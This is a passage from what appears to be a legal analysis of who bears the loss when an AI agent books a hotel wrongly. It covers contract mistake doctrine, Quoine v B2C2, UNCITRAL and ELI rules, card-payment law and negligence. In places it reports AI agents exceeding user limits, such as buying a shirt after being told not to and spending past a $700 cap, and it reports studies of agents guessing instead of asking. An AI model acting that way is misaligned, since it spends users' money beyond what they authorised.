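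In *Donovan v. RRL Corp.* (2001), a newspaper mistakenly advertised a dealer's used Jaguar for $25,995 instead of $37,995, and a customer accepted the advertised price. The California Supreme Court held that the two had a contract but let the dealer cancel it. The dealer had not checked the advertisement, but ordinary carelessness did not bar relief, and the court thought it would be unconscionable to enforce a price almost a third too low. Like the user of an AI agent, the dealer had relied on someone else to carry out an instruction.

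The user in version 3 has a harder case because they have to show a mistaken belief, not just a bad prediction. The hotel could say the user guessed wrongly how the software would behave. The user can answer that when the agent bought the package, they believed it was booking a room for no more than $700, and that this belief was already false. A court could accept that as a mistake about a basic assumption, even though the user was doing something else at the time.

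The effect on the exchange is a bigger problem. The Jaguar dealer would have received $12,000 less than it meant to charge, whereas the hotel in version 3 charges its normal price of $3,000 for the package. The package may be of little use to this user, but the hotel gets no windfall.

Courts also treat a mistake about price differently from a mistake about value. In 1990, a clerk in an Illinois shop misread a price tag and sold a $1,200 baseball card for $12. The owner had a reasonable argument for getting the card back. He would have had almost no argument if he had set the $12 price himself without knowing the card's worth. An AI agent that reads the $3,000 price correctly but overrates the package has made a mistake about value, and the buyer normally bears that risk.

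A user who lets an agent pay without a confirmation step knows that they don't know which room it will book or on what terms. Under section 154, the hotel can also argue that the user treated this limited knowledge as sufficient. This argument is persuasive in version 1, where the user could have written "in total" or asked to see the booking first. It is weaker in version 3, because a user who sets a $700 limit has not knowingly accepted the risk of a $3,000 purchase. A court might still put the risk on the user, who chose the software, rather than on the hotel, which could not see the limit.

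The user's best chance is to show that the hotel had reason to know of the mistake. In version 2, the agent might have typed into the booking form that the guest was attending a conference in another city. In version 3, the order might have included a signed record of the $700 limit. Without a clue like this, all three bookings look like ordinary sales at ordinary prices, and section 153 is unlikely to release the user.

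### The right to correct an electronic error

Section 10 of UETA gives an individual a more direct way out of an automated transaction. It covers a person who makes an error while dealing with another party's electronic agent, such as someone who orders 11 rooms on a hotel website when they meant to order one. The person can cancel the effect of the error if the website gave them no opportunity to prevent or correct it. They must also meet three conditions once they learn of it:

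- They promptly tell the other party about the error and say that they did not intend to be bound.
- They take reasonable steps to return whatever they received, or to destroy it if the other party tells them to.
- They have not used it or received any benefit from it.

The seller's terms cannot remove this right. But a seller can usually prevent it from arising by showing a summary page with the full price and a button to go back.

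Section 10 fits an AI agent's misreading badly. It covers an error "made by the individual", and the official comment treats an electronic agent's error as a system error, governed by any error-checking procedure the parties have agreed on or by the ordinary law of mistake. The user could argue that the vague message was their own error, but they made it while dealing with their own AI, not the hotel's. The hotel's website may also have shown a summary page that the agent clicked through without the user seeing it, in which case the hotel would have provided the opportunity to prevent or correct the error that section 10 requires.

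The result could be different if the hotel deploys the AI. Suppose a guest writes "three nights, around $200" to the hotel's AI, which charges $600 without first showing the total. The guest made an error while dealing with the hotel's electronic agent and had no chance to correct it. They can cancel if they object promptly and do not use the room.

Section 10 also applies when the parties have agreed on a security procedure for detecting errors. If one party follows the procedure and the other would have caught the error by following it but did not, the party who complied can cancel the error's effect. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) argues that a verifiable chain of authority from a person to an AI agent provides the digital equivalent of such a procedure.

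In version 3, the user would have a good claim to cancel if the hotel had agreed with the user that its system would check every order against a signed spending limit, and then skipped the check. Few guests have such an agreement with a hotel they are using for the first time, although a booking platform could write one into its rules.

### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market rate

Under section 153, it matters what the hotel had reason to know, but perhaps no one at the hotel saw the order. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal considered whose knowledge counts when two computer programs make a contract.

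Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and placed most of the standing offers on it. On 13 April 2017, it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that collected prices from other exchanges. Offers on the exchange then dwindled. B2C2, an English firm, traded there using software designed almost entirely by one of its directors, Maxime Boonen. The software needed a price even when the exchange had few offers, so Boonen had given it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin.

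On 19 April, the exchange's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether might not be able to repay it. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's fallback price. In 13 trades, B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for about 309 ether, worth roughly 12 bitcoin at the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. B2C2 sued, relying on a term that made completed orders "irreversible".

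Quoine argued that the trades were not binding because the two customers had been mistaken. Singapore law recognises two forms of unilateral mistake. At common law, a contract is void if one party is mistaken about one of its terms and the other actually knows of the mistake. Under the more flexible rules of equity, a court can set a contract aside if the other party should have known of the mistake and acted unconscionably.

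Quoine lost by four judges to one. Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) notes that the majority included Singapore's Chief Justice and a former Chief Justice of Australia. The majority held that the customers had mistakenly assumed that the exchange would not fail. This was not a mistake about a term of the contracts, because the programs had traded at the stated prices and worked as their programmers intended.

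That reasoning would hurt many users of AI agents, who also complain that they expected the system to work properly. The majority relied on English cases such as *Statoil* (2008), in which a company settled a shipping claim after its employee used the wrong date. The other side noticed the error and said nothing, but the settlement was still binding because the date was not one of its terms. Section 153 allows relief in more cases because it covers mistakes about a basic assumption.

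The majority also considered what B2C2 knew, in case the mistake did count. Both programs were deterministic, meaning they always produced the same output from the same input. The majority therefore looked at what Boonen, B2C2's programmer, knew from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would accept his fallback price, and whether he meant to take advantage of that.

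The trial judge had found that Boonen's main aim was to keep the software running and protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. Boonen had thought a trade at that price unlikely but had not ruled it out. The morning after the trades, he emailed Quoine with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". The majority gave the email little weight because it showed only what he knew after the contracts were made.

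Judge Jonathan Mance dissented. He agreed that the mistake was not about a term, but would have cancelled the trades in equity. In his view, a court should ask what a reasonable trader who knew what was happening would have thought. Mance found the answer in Boonen's email, which showed that Boonen recognised a serious error as soon as he saw the trades. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords," Mance wrote, and people do not submit to whatever a malfunctioning system does. He accepted that Quoine had been careless, but did not think this justified giving B2C2 a windfall. Equity could still protect an innocent buyer if B2C2 had already sold the bitcoin.

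The majority thought Mance's approach artificial because the parties had chosen to trade without a final human check and had not bargained for a right to review the results. This describes professional traders fairly well, but it is less true of someone who asks an AI agent to find a hotel room. Mance's test is also easier to apply to ordinary shopping. A hotel website's programmer has no particular guest in mind, so asking what the programmer foresaw will rarely help a user, however strange the order.

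Mance's test would not release the user from an ordinary-looking booking, though. He gave the example of someone who states a price per pound when they mean per piece, and another trader who knows the market well enough to notice the mistake. Version 1 also involves a mistake about the unit, but the hotel's price is correct and normal, so even a manager who read the order would see nothing wrong.

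A language model can give different answers to the same request, so the majority's reasoning about deterministic programs does not automatically cover it. This difference matters less when an AI agent books through an ordinary website, because the court would need to know what the hotel knew, and the hotel's website is usually deterministic even if the user's agent is not.

The case is harder when the hotel also sells through an AI agent. Suppose the user's agent tells the hotel's agent, "My limit is $700", and the two agree on the $3,000 package anyway. No employee read the message, and whoever set up the hotel's agent could not have known about it. Under the majority's approach, the hotel might have no knowledge of the mistake. Under Mance's approach, a reasonable person who knew what the agents had said would see the mistake immediately. Mance's approach is better, because otherwise a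 business could avoid knowing its customers' limits by having software read their messages.

### Article 8 of the UN Model Law

Article 7 of UNCITRAL's Model Law attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses it, even if the outcome was unexpected. Article 8 limits the effect of that rule. Under UNCITRAL's text, the other party to the contract cannot rely on the action if, in the light of all the circumstances:

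1. the party to whom the law attributes the action "could not reasonably have expected" it, and
2. the other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the first party did not expect it.

The user must satisfy both conditions, but they do not have to show that the exchange was unbalanced or that enforcing it would be unconscionable, as they might under section 153. Article 8 can defeat the whole contract or only one term. It applies "unless otherwise agreed", so a hotel could try to exclude it in its booking terms.

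In its guide, UNCITRAL explains that a court should judge objectively what the user could have expected when the system acted. The purpose of the contract, the type of transaction, trade practice and any information the user had about the system are all relevant, though that information might not be decisive if the user could not readily understand it. A provider's general warning that its AI "can make mistakes" should therefore not mean that a user expects every possible mistake.

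During the drafting, some participants described an action as unexpected if the party would have refused the contract, or insisted on fundamentally different terms, had it known of the action from the start. Article 8 covers both software that malfunctions and software that works as designed but produces a surprising result. It does not cover a person's own typing errors, which a separate UN convention addresses.

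The user probably fails the first condition in version 1, because they could reasonably have expected the agent to read "$200" as a nightly price. They have a better argument in version 2, because they could expect an agent with access to their calendar to find the right city. In version 3, they plainly could not have expected a $3,000 purchase after setting a $700 limit. But the user would normally fail the second condition in versions 2 and 3, because the hotel saw only an ordinary order.

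Article 8 also leaves open part of the dispute in *Quoine*. UNCITRAL says the second condition can depend on what a reasonable person "in the same situation" as the other party would have known. If that person sees only what the hotel's staff saw, the user usually loses when the order was fully automated, but the test is closer to Mance's if the person sees everything the hotel's system received.

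The whole article is optional. UNCITRAL printed it in square brackets, with a footnote inviting states to include it if they want a specific rule on unexpected actions. Some participants in the drafting thought existing law was adequate and feared that a separate rule would interfere with it. Others thought such a rule would help countries whose law had gaps.

There is also no sign that any state has enacted the Model Law. The status table UNCITRAL (2026) published on 1 September has no column for it, so it records no enactments. A state might have borrowed some of the wording without appearing in the table, but an American user cannot currently rely on Article 8 unless the contract adopts it.

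### The European rules for consumers

Members of the European Law Institute (ELI), a non-profit that drafts proposals for European law, adopted model rules on AI shopping assistants in April 2025, according to *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025). The 25 articles cover contracts between consumers and businesses. They are meant to guide legislators and are not binding by themselves.

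The European Law Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025) describes two articles relevant to a mistaken purchase. Article 6 requires the supplier of an assistant to ask the consumer to confirm a contract, give them a chance to object, or let them opt out entirely. Article 22 limits the attribution of an assistant's actions to the consumer when the assistant departs from reasonable expectations. The ELI presents Article 22 as a safeguard against malfunction and overreach.

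A confirmation step would probably have prevented all three hotel disputes. In version 1, a user who saw "three nights, $600 in total, non-refundable" would have noticed the misunderstanding. A chance to object gives less protection, because it works only if the user sees the message in time.

Article 22 would help most in version 3, since no consumer would reasonably expect an assistant to spend more than four times a stated limit. It would probably also help in version 2, at least if the calendar was accurate. Version 1 is less clear, and Article 22 might leave the consumer with the $600 booking, since a nightly price is the usual reading.

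The ELI's description of Article 22 includes no requirement that the seller knew, or should have known, that the consumer did not expect the purchase. That requirement protects the hotel under Article 8, so the same $3,000 order could bind a user under the UN rule but not under the European one.

### Three definitions of an unexpected outcome

Businesses can put similar rules in their contracts without waiting for legislation. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers wording that the ELI is developing with UNCITRAL. The ELI has not yet approved the draft, dated 28 May 2026. Two businesses could use the wording in a long-term agreement, or a platform could include it in its terms for business users.

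The draft offers three definitions of an "unexpected outcome". The parties can measure the system's action against the parameters and purposes in their contract, what they could reasonably expect, or the parameters and objectives the user set.

The choice could decide the outcome of version 1. Suppose the user is a small firm with an agreement that lets its AI agent book standard rooms from a hotel chain at up to $250 a night. An employee types the usual message, meaning $200 for the whole stay, and the agent books three nights for $600.

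| Measure of the outcome | Likely result in version 1 | What could change the result |
|---|---|---|
| The parties' contract | Expected, because the price is below $250 a night | The contract also limits each booking to $500 in total |
| Reasonable expectations | Probably expected, because hotels price by the night | The firm has always booked the chain's $65 rooms, and some were available |
| The user's parameters or objectives | Unexpected if the objective was a $200 stay, but expected if only the ordinary meaning of the words counts | The agent's settings contain a clear limit, either per night or in total |

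The contract is the easiest measure to apply, since both sides can read it, but it doesn't include the instruction for this particular trip. Reasonable expectations are more flexible but give the parties more to argue about. The user's settings come closest to what the user wanted, but the chain may not be able to see them. They also leave the original ambiguity, because "around $200" is no clearer as an objective than as an instruction.

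The draft reduces the danger of hidden settings by requiring each party to match its system's settings to the limits in the contract. A firm that agreed to $250 a night but secretly set its agent to $200 a stay might therefore be in breach. The requirement also works only if the system lets the user set limits, as Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner point out.

The parties must also decide what happens after an unexpected outcome. In one version of the draft, the action does not bind the firm. In others, the firm must promptly notify the hotel chain that it rejects the booking, and one of these makes the booking binding if the notice is late. Another version lets the firm object and ask the chain to review the booking but releases it only if the chain agrees, which gives the firm little more than it could have obtained by calling the hotel.

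All three definitions apply whether or not the chain knew that the firm was surprised. Disregarding the chain's knowledge is easier to defend in a contract between businesses than in a law, because the chain has agreed to the risk and can charge for it. A business would need to change the terms before using them with consumers, whom EU law protects against unfair contract terms.

### Whether these rules are fair to sellers

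At the ELI's webinar, Sophia Tang, a professor at Wuhan University, raised concerns about fairness to traders when a consumer's assistant behaves unpredictably. The hotel in version 3 advertised an accurate price, received a complete order and reserved the room. If the consumer can cancel, the hotel may lose a sale because of software it did not choose and a spending limit it never saw. It could respond by refusing orders from AI agents or raising prices for everyone.

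Tang also questioned whether the ELI's approach, which treats assistants as tools, differs from agency law. The two are clearly similar in version 3, where Article 22 gives the $700 limit much the same effect as a limit on a human agent's actual authority. But agency law balances this with apparent authority, which can protect the seller. Article 8 gives the seller comparable protection through its second condition, while Article 22 appears to give less.

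A common reply, which webinar participants also discussed, is that the agent's provider can best avoid the risk. The provider can build price checks and a confirmation step into the agent, whereas the hotel cannot change the user's software and an ordinary user can do only what the settings allow.

Tang and Dirk Staudenmayer, a European Commission official, warned that heavy obligations on suppliers could discourage innovation. That is a reason to limit what suppliers owe, especially for reasonable misreadings like the one in version 1. It is a much weaker reason when an agent ignores a number the user typed, since software can easily check a price against a limit.

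The argument about suppliers still supports making the provider pay, not the hotel. Article 22 by itself only moves the loss from the consumer to the seller. The European Law Institute included a separate chapter on suppliers' liability to third parties, which could let a seller pass the loss on to the provider. A legislature that adopted Article 22 without such a rule would leave the hotel paying for the provider's error. Under Article 8, the user in version 3 would usually stay bound and have to pursue the provider under its service terms or another rule.

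## Disputing the charge: card and bank payment rules

A user who finds a $3,000 conference package on a card statement will probably first ask the bank that issued the card for their money back, rather than sue the hotel. If the bank agrees, it can use a chargeback, which takes the payment back from the seller through the seller's bank. The user's chances depend partly on whether they saved a credit or debit card with the agent.

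### The $50 cap on credit cards

The Truth in Lending Act, a US federal statute, limits what a cardholder owes for unauthorised use of a credit card to no more than $50. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* (2014), part of Regulation Z, defines unauthorised use as another person's use of the card without "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and without any benefit to the cardholder.

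For an online order, the cardholder may owe nothing. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency in charge of the regulation, explains why in its official commentary, *Comment for 1026.12*. If someone without authority orders online using only the details printed on a card, the issuer can't charge the cardholder even the $50, because the issuer provided no way to identify who was ordering.

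The user in version 3 would therefore owe nothing if the purchase was unauthorised use, but that is hard to establish. The CFPB leaves the meaning of authority to state law, so the answer may again depend on whether a saved card creates apparent authority. The CFPB also says that if a cardholder gives a card to someone, "such as a family member or coworker", who then "exceeds the authority given", the cardholder is liable for those purchases until they tell the issuer that the person may no longer use the card.

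A claim can also fail because the user benefited from the charge. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from a trade body for US retail banks, cites a Connecticut case in which a cardholder's claim failed because he received $25 a month for letting someone else use his account. A user who sleeps in the $600 room in version 1 has clearly benefited too.

The issuer has to prove that the use was authorised, and it must investigate reasonably before it holds the cardholder liable. It can compare the charge with earlier purchases and ask for documents. It can't reject a claim solely because the cardholder hasn't filed a police report.

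### The cardholder who set a $350 limit

The D.C. Court of Appeals decided a case close to version 3 in *Stieger v. Chevy Chase Sav. Bank, FSB* (1995). Paul Stieger had lent his Visa card to a Ms. Garrett to rent a car and pay for a hotel on a business trip. He said he had written to the hotel limiting her to $350. She spent more than that at the hotel and also used the card for things he never approved.

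Stieger disputed fifteen charges. Garrett had signed for thirteen of them as "P. Stieger", which matched the signature on the card. She had apparently signed the card herself after his signature wore off. The court held him liable for those thirteen charges, including the full hotel bill, but not for the two she had signed in her own name.

The majority reasoned that by lending the card for one purpose, Stieger had made it look as if Garrett could use it for others. He could have refused to lend it, asked the bank for a lower credit limit, or reported the first purchase he hadn't approved. Most courts had decided similar cases the same way. In an Alabama case, a cardholder who had told a business associate not to spend more than $500 still had to pay for everything the associate charged.

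Judge Ruiz dissented, arguing that the majority treated the card like "a master key" and that Garrett's forged signature was Garrett's conduct, not Stieger's. Her view fits the *Restatement* better, since apparent authority must come from something the principal said or did. It also suits AI agents, which usually enter a card number without a signature for the seller to compare. But the majority's view has more support in the case law and matches the CFPB's comment about a person who exceeds their authority.

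The majority accepted that a letter limiting Garrett to $350 would have protected Stieger if the hotel had received it. Stieger lost on this point because he couldn't produce a copy. The user in version 3 has good evidence of the $700 limit, but the hotel never received notice of it, so under *Stieger* the limit probably doesn't help.

### Debit cards and bank transfers

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E cover payments from a consumer's bank account, including debit card purchases. The CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* defines an unauthorised transfer as one initiated "by a person other than the consumer without actual authority" and from which the consumer receives no benefit. This definition looks more generous to consumers than the credit card rule because it doesn't mention apparent authority.

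An exception removes most of the advantage. It excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer gave an "access device" (a card, a code or any other means of getting into the account), until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. If the person exceeds the authority given, the CFPB considers the consumer "fully liable". A user who calls the bank after finding the $3,000 charge can therefore protect themselves against the agent's next purchase but not this one.

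Where the exception doesn't apply, the consumer's liability depends on how quickly they report the problem. It is at most $50 if they tell the bank within two business days of learning that the card was lost or stolen, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*. After those two days the limit rises to $500, and the Consumer Bankers Association notes that no limit applies if the consumer doesn't report the transfers within 60 days.

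The credit and debit card rules are more alike than their opening definitions suggest, because both can make a consumer pay when someone they trusted with a card does more than they allowed. A credit card user can at least argue that the agent had no authority under state law. A debit card user who handed over the card will usually lose the dispute.

Firms that pay by wire have less protection. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, explains that state law lets a bank and a business customer agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure. If the bank follows it in good faith, the payment generally binds the customer even if nobody authorised it.

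### Software and the word "person"

Both definitions refer to use or transfers by a "person", which Regulation E, like agency law, limits to human beings and organisations. If an AI agent is not a person, the $3,000 payment was not initiated by "a person other than the consumer", so it was not an unauthorised transfer. It would therefore not help a debit card user to argue that the exception can't apply because they never gave the card to a person.

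The exception applies even if the user argues that the provider made the payment, since a company is a person and the user gave it the card. The same is true if the software itself is treated as a person. On all three readings, a debit card user who saved the card with the agent bears the loss as far as the bank is concerned.

The word "person" raises a similar problem for credit card users. If the software is only a tool, the cardholder made the purchase, and the $50 cap on liability for unauthorized use doesn't apply. If the provider counts as the person using the card, the CFPB's comment on people who exceed the authority a cardholder gave them suggests that the cardholder is liable.

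Goodwin calls the dispute between user and bank "largely settled" in the bank's favour, whether the user gave the credentials to a human or an AI. The Consumer Bankers Association's members would benefit from that reading, but the Association considers it unclear whether a consumer who gives an AI agent access to an account has "provided" an access device, or whether permission to shop creates authority to use a credit card.

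Lande (2026), in *New Reg E Liability*, warns that banks could have to pay for AI agents' mistakes. Lande imagines an agent that buys 260 chicken nuggets with a consumer's debit card, and asks whether someone fraudulently induced the consumer to hand over the card details by suggesting that the agent would never make such a purchase. Regulation E treats a transfer as unauthorised if a person obtained the access device through fraud. That rule might cover a provider that lied about a spending control it knew didn't work, but an honest provider whose software makes a mistake hasn't defrauded anyone, so Goodwin's reading is stronger for ordinary errors.

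### Disputing a charge that was authorised

Credit card users can also dispute a charge for goods or services that they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed, whether or not the agent had authority to make the purchase. Goodwin expects some consumers to use this right just because they dislike what their agent chose. Issuers try to screen out such claims. U.S. Bank, for example, tells customers that they can't dispute authorised purchases they later regret or transactions "delivered as agreed".

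In version 1, the hotel supplied the room it sold, so the user cannot dispute the charge this way. The user has a stronger argument in version 3. If they tell the hotel straight away that they don't want the package, and never check in, they can say they did not accept it. The hotel will answer that the agent accepted it for them, and Regulation Z recognises acceptance by someone the consumer has designated. But a user who asked for a room under $700 can reasonably deny having designated anyone to accept a $3,000 package.

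A credit card user can also raise against the issuer any claim or defence they have against the seller, if the seller won't resolve the dispute. The CFPB notes that this right creates no new defences. The right would help in version 3 if the contract did not bind the user, for example because the agent had no apparent authority. It covers only the part of the charge that the user hasn't yet paid, and it generally requires a purchase in the user's home state or within 100 miles of their address. The parties could argue about where an online hotel booking took place.

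When a dispute of this kind succeeds, the seller bears the loss in practice. Goodwin adds that sellers with many chargebacks risk being penalized or losing their card payment processor. Large merchants can shift the risk to the agent's provider by contract, but a small hotel probably can't. But a chargeback doesn't cancel the contract, so a hotel with a valid contract could still sue the user for the price.

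Card companies sometimes offer more protection than the law requires. The major networks promise cardholders "zero liability" for unauthorised transactions, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) notes, but that promise doesn't help if the issuer considers the agent's purchase authorised. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* reported in November 2026 that American Express was the only credit card provider protecting customers against incorrect AI purchases. The Consumer Bankers Association is concerned that agents may choose cheaper payment systems, such as those based on cryptocurrency, that lack the usual card protections.

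### What a signed mandate can prove

Stieger needed a copy of his letter and proof that the hotel had received it. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) could provide both. According to its overview, existing payment systems assume that a human starts each payment, so liability is unclear when an agent does. AP2 uses mandates, which are records that the user signs cryptographically. Anyone with the matching public key can check which key signed a record and whether anyone has changed it since.

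In the design Google announced in September 2025, a purchase with the user present works like this:

1. The user asks for something, and the system records the request in an intent mandate.
2. The agent finds an offer and shows the user a cart with the exact items and price.
3. The user approves the cart by signing a cart mandate.
4. The system links the signed cart to the payment, so that the parties can later check that the charge matches what the user approved.

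If the user won't be present, they sign a more detailed intent mandate in advance, with conditions such as a price limit and a deadline. The agent can then complete the purchase without asking again if it meets those conditions.

If the hotel in version 3 received a signed mandate with the $700 limit before accepting the order, the limit would work like the letter Stieger couldn't produce. A mandate that reached only the card issuer would be less certain to help. Regulation E's exception ends when the consumer tells the bank that a person's transfers are "no longer authorized", and a spending limit isn't quite the same as that notice.

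Without such a record, each company may see only part of what happened. In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), the researcher Aashis Luitel describes a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 "but do not buy it". The agent buys one anyway. The shop sees a valid login, which the user may have approved weeks earlier, the payment company sees a charge, and only the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy.

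A mandate that only repeats the words "three nights, around $200" leaves version 1 just as ambiguous. Luitel suggests that the provider turn the request into precise limits and have the user approve them before the agent starts. The user would then see "$200 a night, $600 in total" and could correct it. But if the user signs without reading, the signed mandate would be good evidence against them.

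According to Goodwin, Visa requires providers of agent payments to register, verify the user's instruction, enforce controls that match what the user delegated, and keep the details of each transaction. Complying may protect a provider from network fines, but it doesn't prevent the user from suing. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents authorised to act for users to keep real-time records. Luitel points out that the bill doesn't expressly require a single chain of evidence linking the records of the provider, the shop and the payment company.

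### Whether the provider should pay instead

PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) describes a panel at the November 2026 annual conference of The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large banks. The panel discussed how banks could verify what a shopper had delegated, since a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. An enforcement attorney from New York argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions.

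That would move the $3,000 in version 3 to the provider, but it would not help in version 1, where the agent stayed within a fair reading of what the user wrote.

The majority in *Stieger* would answer that the cardholder chose whom to trust with the card and could have asked for a lower limit. That was a fair point about Garrett, whom Stieger knew, but it is less persuasive about an AI agent, because the user can't inspect how the software handles a limit, while the provider can test it. Wagman suggests putting the loss on whoever can prevent it most cheaply. That is almost certainly the provider for a typed limit, but it may be the user for an ambiguous "$200".

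Banks would rather not wait for legislation, and the Consumer Bankers Association thinks private network rules that bind developers, merchants and banks could protect consumers, as card network rules have done. Wagman doubts that private rules will settle liability well, because everyone negotiating them would prefer someone else to pay. Chargeback rules show that networks can allocate losses, but users have no say in writing those rules either.

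Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that major banks are moving to keep AI agents out of customer accounts, which would help them avoid the risk. It also reports that lawyers expect the growing use of agents to lead to litigation over consumer protection law. *New York's top financial regulator zeroing in on agentic commerce* (Pizzolato, 2026) reports that the state's acting financial superintendent, Kaitlin Asrow, said in June 2026 that she wanted to maintain long-standing consumer protections as AI spreads. Her comment doesn't settle whether those protections cover an agent's mistake.

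The UK has gone further for fraud victims. When a fraudster tricks a consumer into sending a bank payment, the sending bank or payment firm must usually reimburse the consumer, up to £85,000, and the recipient's bank or payment firm covers half the cost (Freshfields, 2026). A misread instruction isn't fraud, so the scheme doesn't cover any of the three hotel bookings. Freshfields warns that a similar rule for AI agents could be very expensive for payment firms because agents can authorise payments so quickly. It suggests that payment firms share the risk with agent developers by contract, which would put some of the loss on developers, as the New York attorney wants.

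### Versions 1 and 3 on each card

| Booking | Credit card | Debit card |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1: $600 for three nights | The user pays, because the agent had authority and the hotel supplied the room it sold | The user pays, for the same reasons |
| Version 3: $3,000 package | The $50 cap probably doesn't apply, but the user may recover the money from the hotel by promptly disputing the charge as not accepted | The user probably pays, unless the bank or card network offers more than the law requires |

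In version 1, the user has no good grounds to dispute the extra $400 on either card. Asking the hotel for a goodwill refund would probably work better than asking the bank for a chargeback.

The type of card matters much more in version 3. A credit card user should tell the hotel and the issuer at once that they reject the package, and should not use any part of it. They should describe the problem accurately, because if they call the purchase fraud, the issuer may reply that the user gave the agent the card. If the dispute succeeds, the hotel loses the $3,000 but may be able to resell the room.

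A debit card user also benefits from acting quickly, because notice to the bank protects them against further purchases and the card network may still allow a chargeback. If the bank refuses, the user, who has already paid the $3,000, has to seek it from the hotel or the provider. Goodwin notes that payment law does not resolve the dispute between user and provider, so a claim against the provider has to be based on other law, such as negligence.

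## Negligence: what a careful provider, deployer or user would have done

In version 2 of the hotel example, the user paid $600 for a room in the wrong city, although a calendar the agent could access showed the right one. If the hotel and the bank refuse to return the money, the user may claim that the provider was negligent in building the agent. Negligence is the part of tort law that compensates people for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care.

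The user would have to prove that the provider owed them a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm. The case for a breach in version 2 is strong, but the claim could still fail because American courts often refuse negligence damages for purely financial loss.

### Who has to take care

A provider decides how its agent handles gaps in an instruction and when the agent can pay without asking. A careful provider would test for common misreadings before release, fix the ones it easily could, and tell users about the rest. A careful deployer would test the agent against its own prices and policies, because its customers rely on the agent's answers, as Moffatt relied on those of Air Canada's chatbot.

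Users can owe a duty too. Gabison and Xian describe how a third party could bring a claim against the person who delegated a task for negligent selection (choosing an agent without reasonable checks) or negligent supervision (failing to monitor it). A firm that let an untested agent reserve rooms at fifty hotels and ignored the first ten complaints might face both claims. A user's carelessness can also reduce what they recover from someone else.

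Much of the scholarship on AI liability favours other rules, such as strict liability. Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, defends negligence because it is flexible enough for general-purpose models and takes account of the benefits a risky activity brings to other people. For example, an agent that asked three rounds of questions before every booking would cause fewer losses but save users little time.

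### How often agents ask

A provider has to guard only against harm it could reasonably foresee, so it could argue that nobody predicted this agent would choose this city for this user. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, a *Journal of Tort Law* article about personal injuries, argues that developers should not escape liability merely because the path to the harm was novel or obscure. Yao accepts that foreseeing a general class of failure can help establish a duty, but adds that it doesn't settle how to divide the fault among several parties.

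The general failure is acting on a guess, which several research groups measured in 2026. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta et al., 2026) ran 300 sessions in which three models received incomplete office tasks and could ask a simulated user questions. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) gave ten older models 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. Wen et al. and Huang et al. also counted the questions models asked when given incomplete instructions.

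| Study | What the researchers tested | How often the agent or model asked |
|---|---|---|
| Gulati and colleagues | Incomplete office tasks | GPT-5.2 in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, Gemini 3 Flash in none |
| Wen and colleagues | Research questions with all the important details removed | GPT-5.4 in 13% to 18% of runs, two smaller research agents in at most 2% |
| Huang and colleagues | Tasks with unclear goals, context or constraints | 26.6% of runs in one harness, 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three |
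| Su and Cardie | Ambiguous factual questions | At most about 5% of answers |

Guessing was common in all four studies, though the rates aren't directly comparable because the tasks differed and only some of the agents had a tool for asking. On the vaguest questions in Wen and colleagues' test, the agents showed no sign of noticing a gap in 48% to 93% of runs, depending on the agent and the set of questions.

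A model may detect an ambiguity and still not ask about it. When Su and Cardie told models to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. Without that instruction, the same models almost always answered without asking for clarification. They also tended to call clear questions ambiguous, so a provider couldn't simply make its agent stop whenever the model flagged an instruction as ambiguous.

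The harness results matter for breach because they suggest a provider can change how often its agent asks questions without building a new model. Huang and colleagues found that average request rates varied about twice as much between harnesses as between models. The harness whose agents asked most often had a slightly lower success rate than the best one, but the researchers estimated that it would have had the highest rate by a wide margin if users had answered the questions in full.

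A provider also can't rely on its success rate to show that its agent understands people. *EgoUseBench* (2026) gave agents an ambiguous request and images from the user's point of view, and tested whether they could pick the right item on a website. The researchers reviewed 64 successful runs by three of the agents. In 55 of those runs, the agent chose while at least two items still fitted the request, and in only three, it had received an answer that made clear which item the user meant. Most of the successes were lucky guesses, which a provider that looked only at complaints would miss.

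Version 2 involves a more serious failure, because the agent could have found the answer. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, one task was safe to complete and the other contained a reason to refuse or ask, such as a missing detail or conflicting evidence. The models handled 80.6% of the safe tasks correctly but only 59.1% of the others. When the reason to refuse or ask emerged during the task, the agent had already received it in a tool's output in 74% of the failures. The models were no more cautious when a task would change something than when it only required a report.

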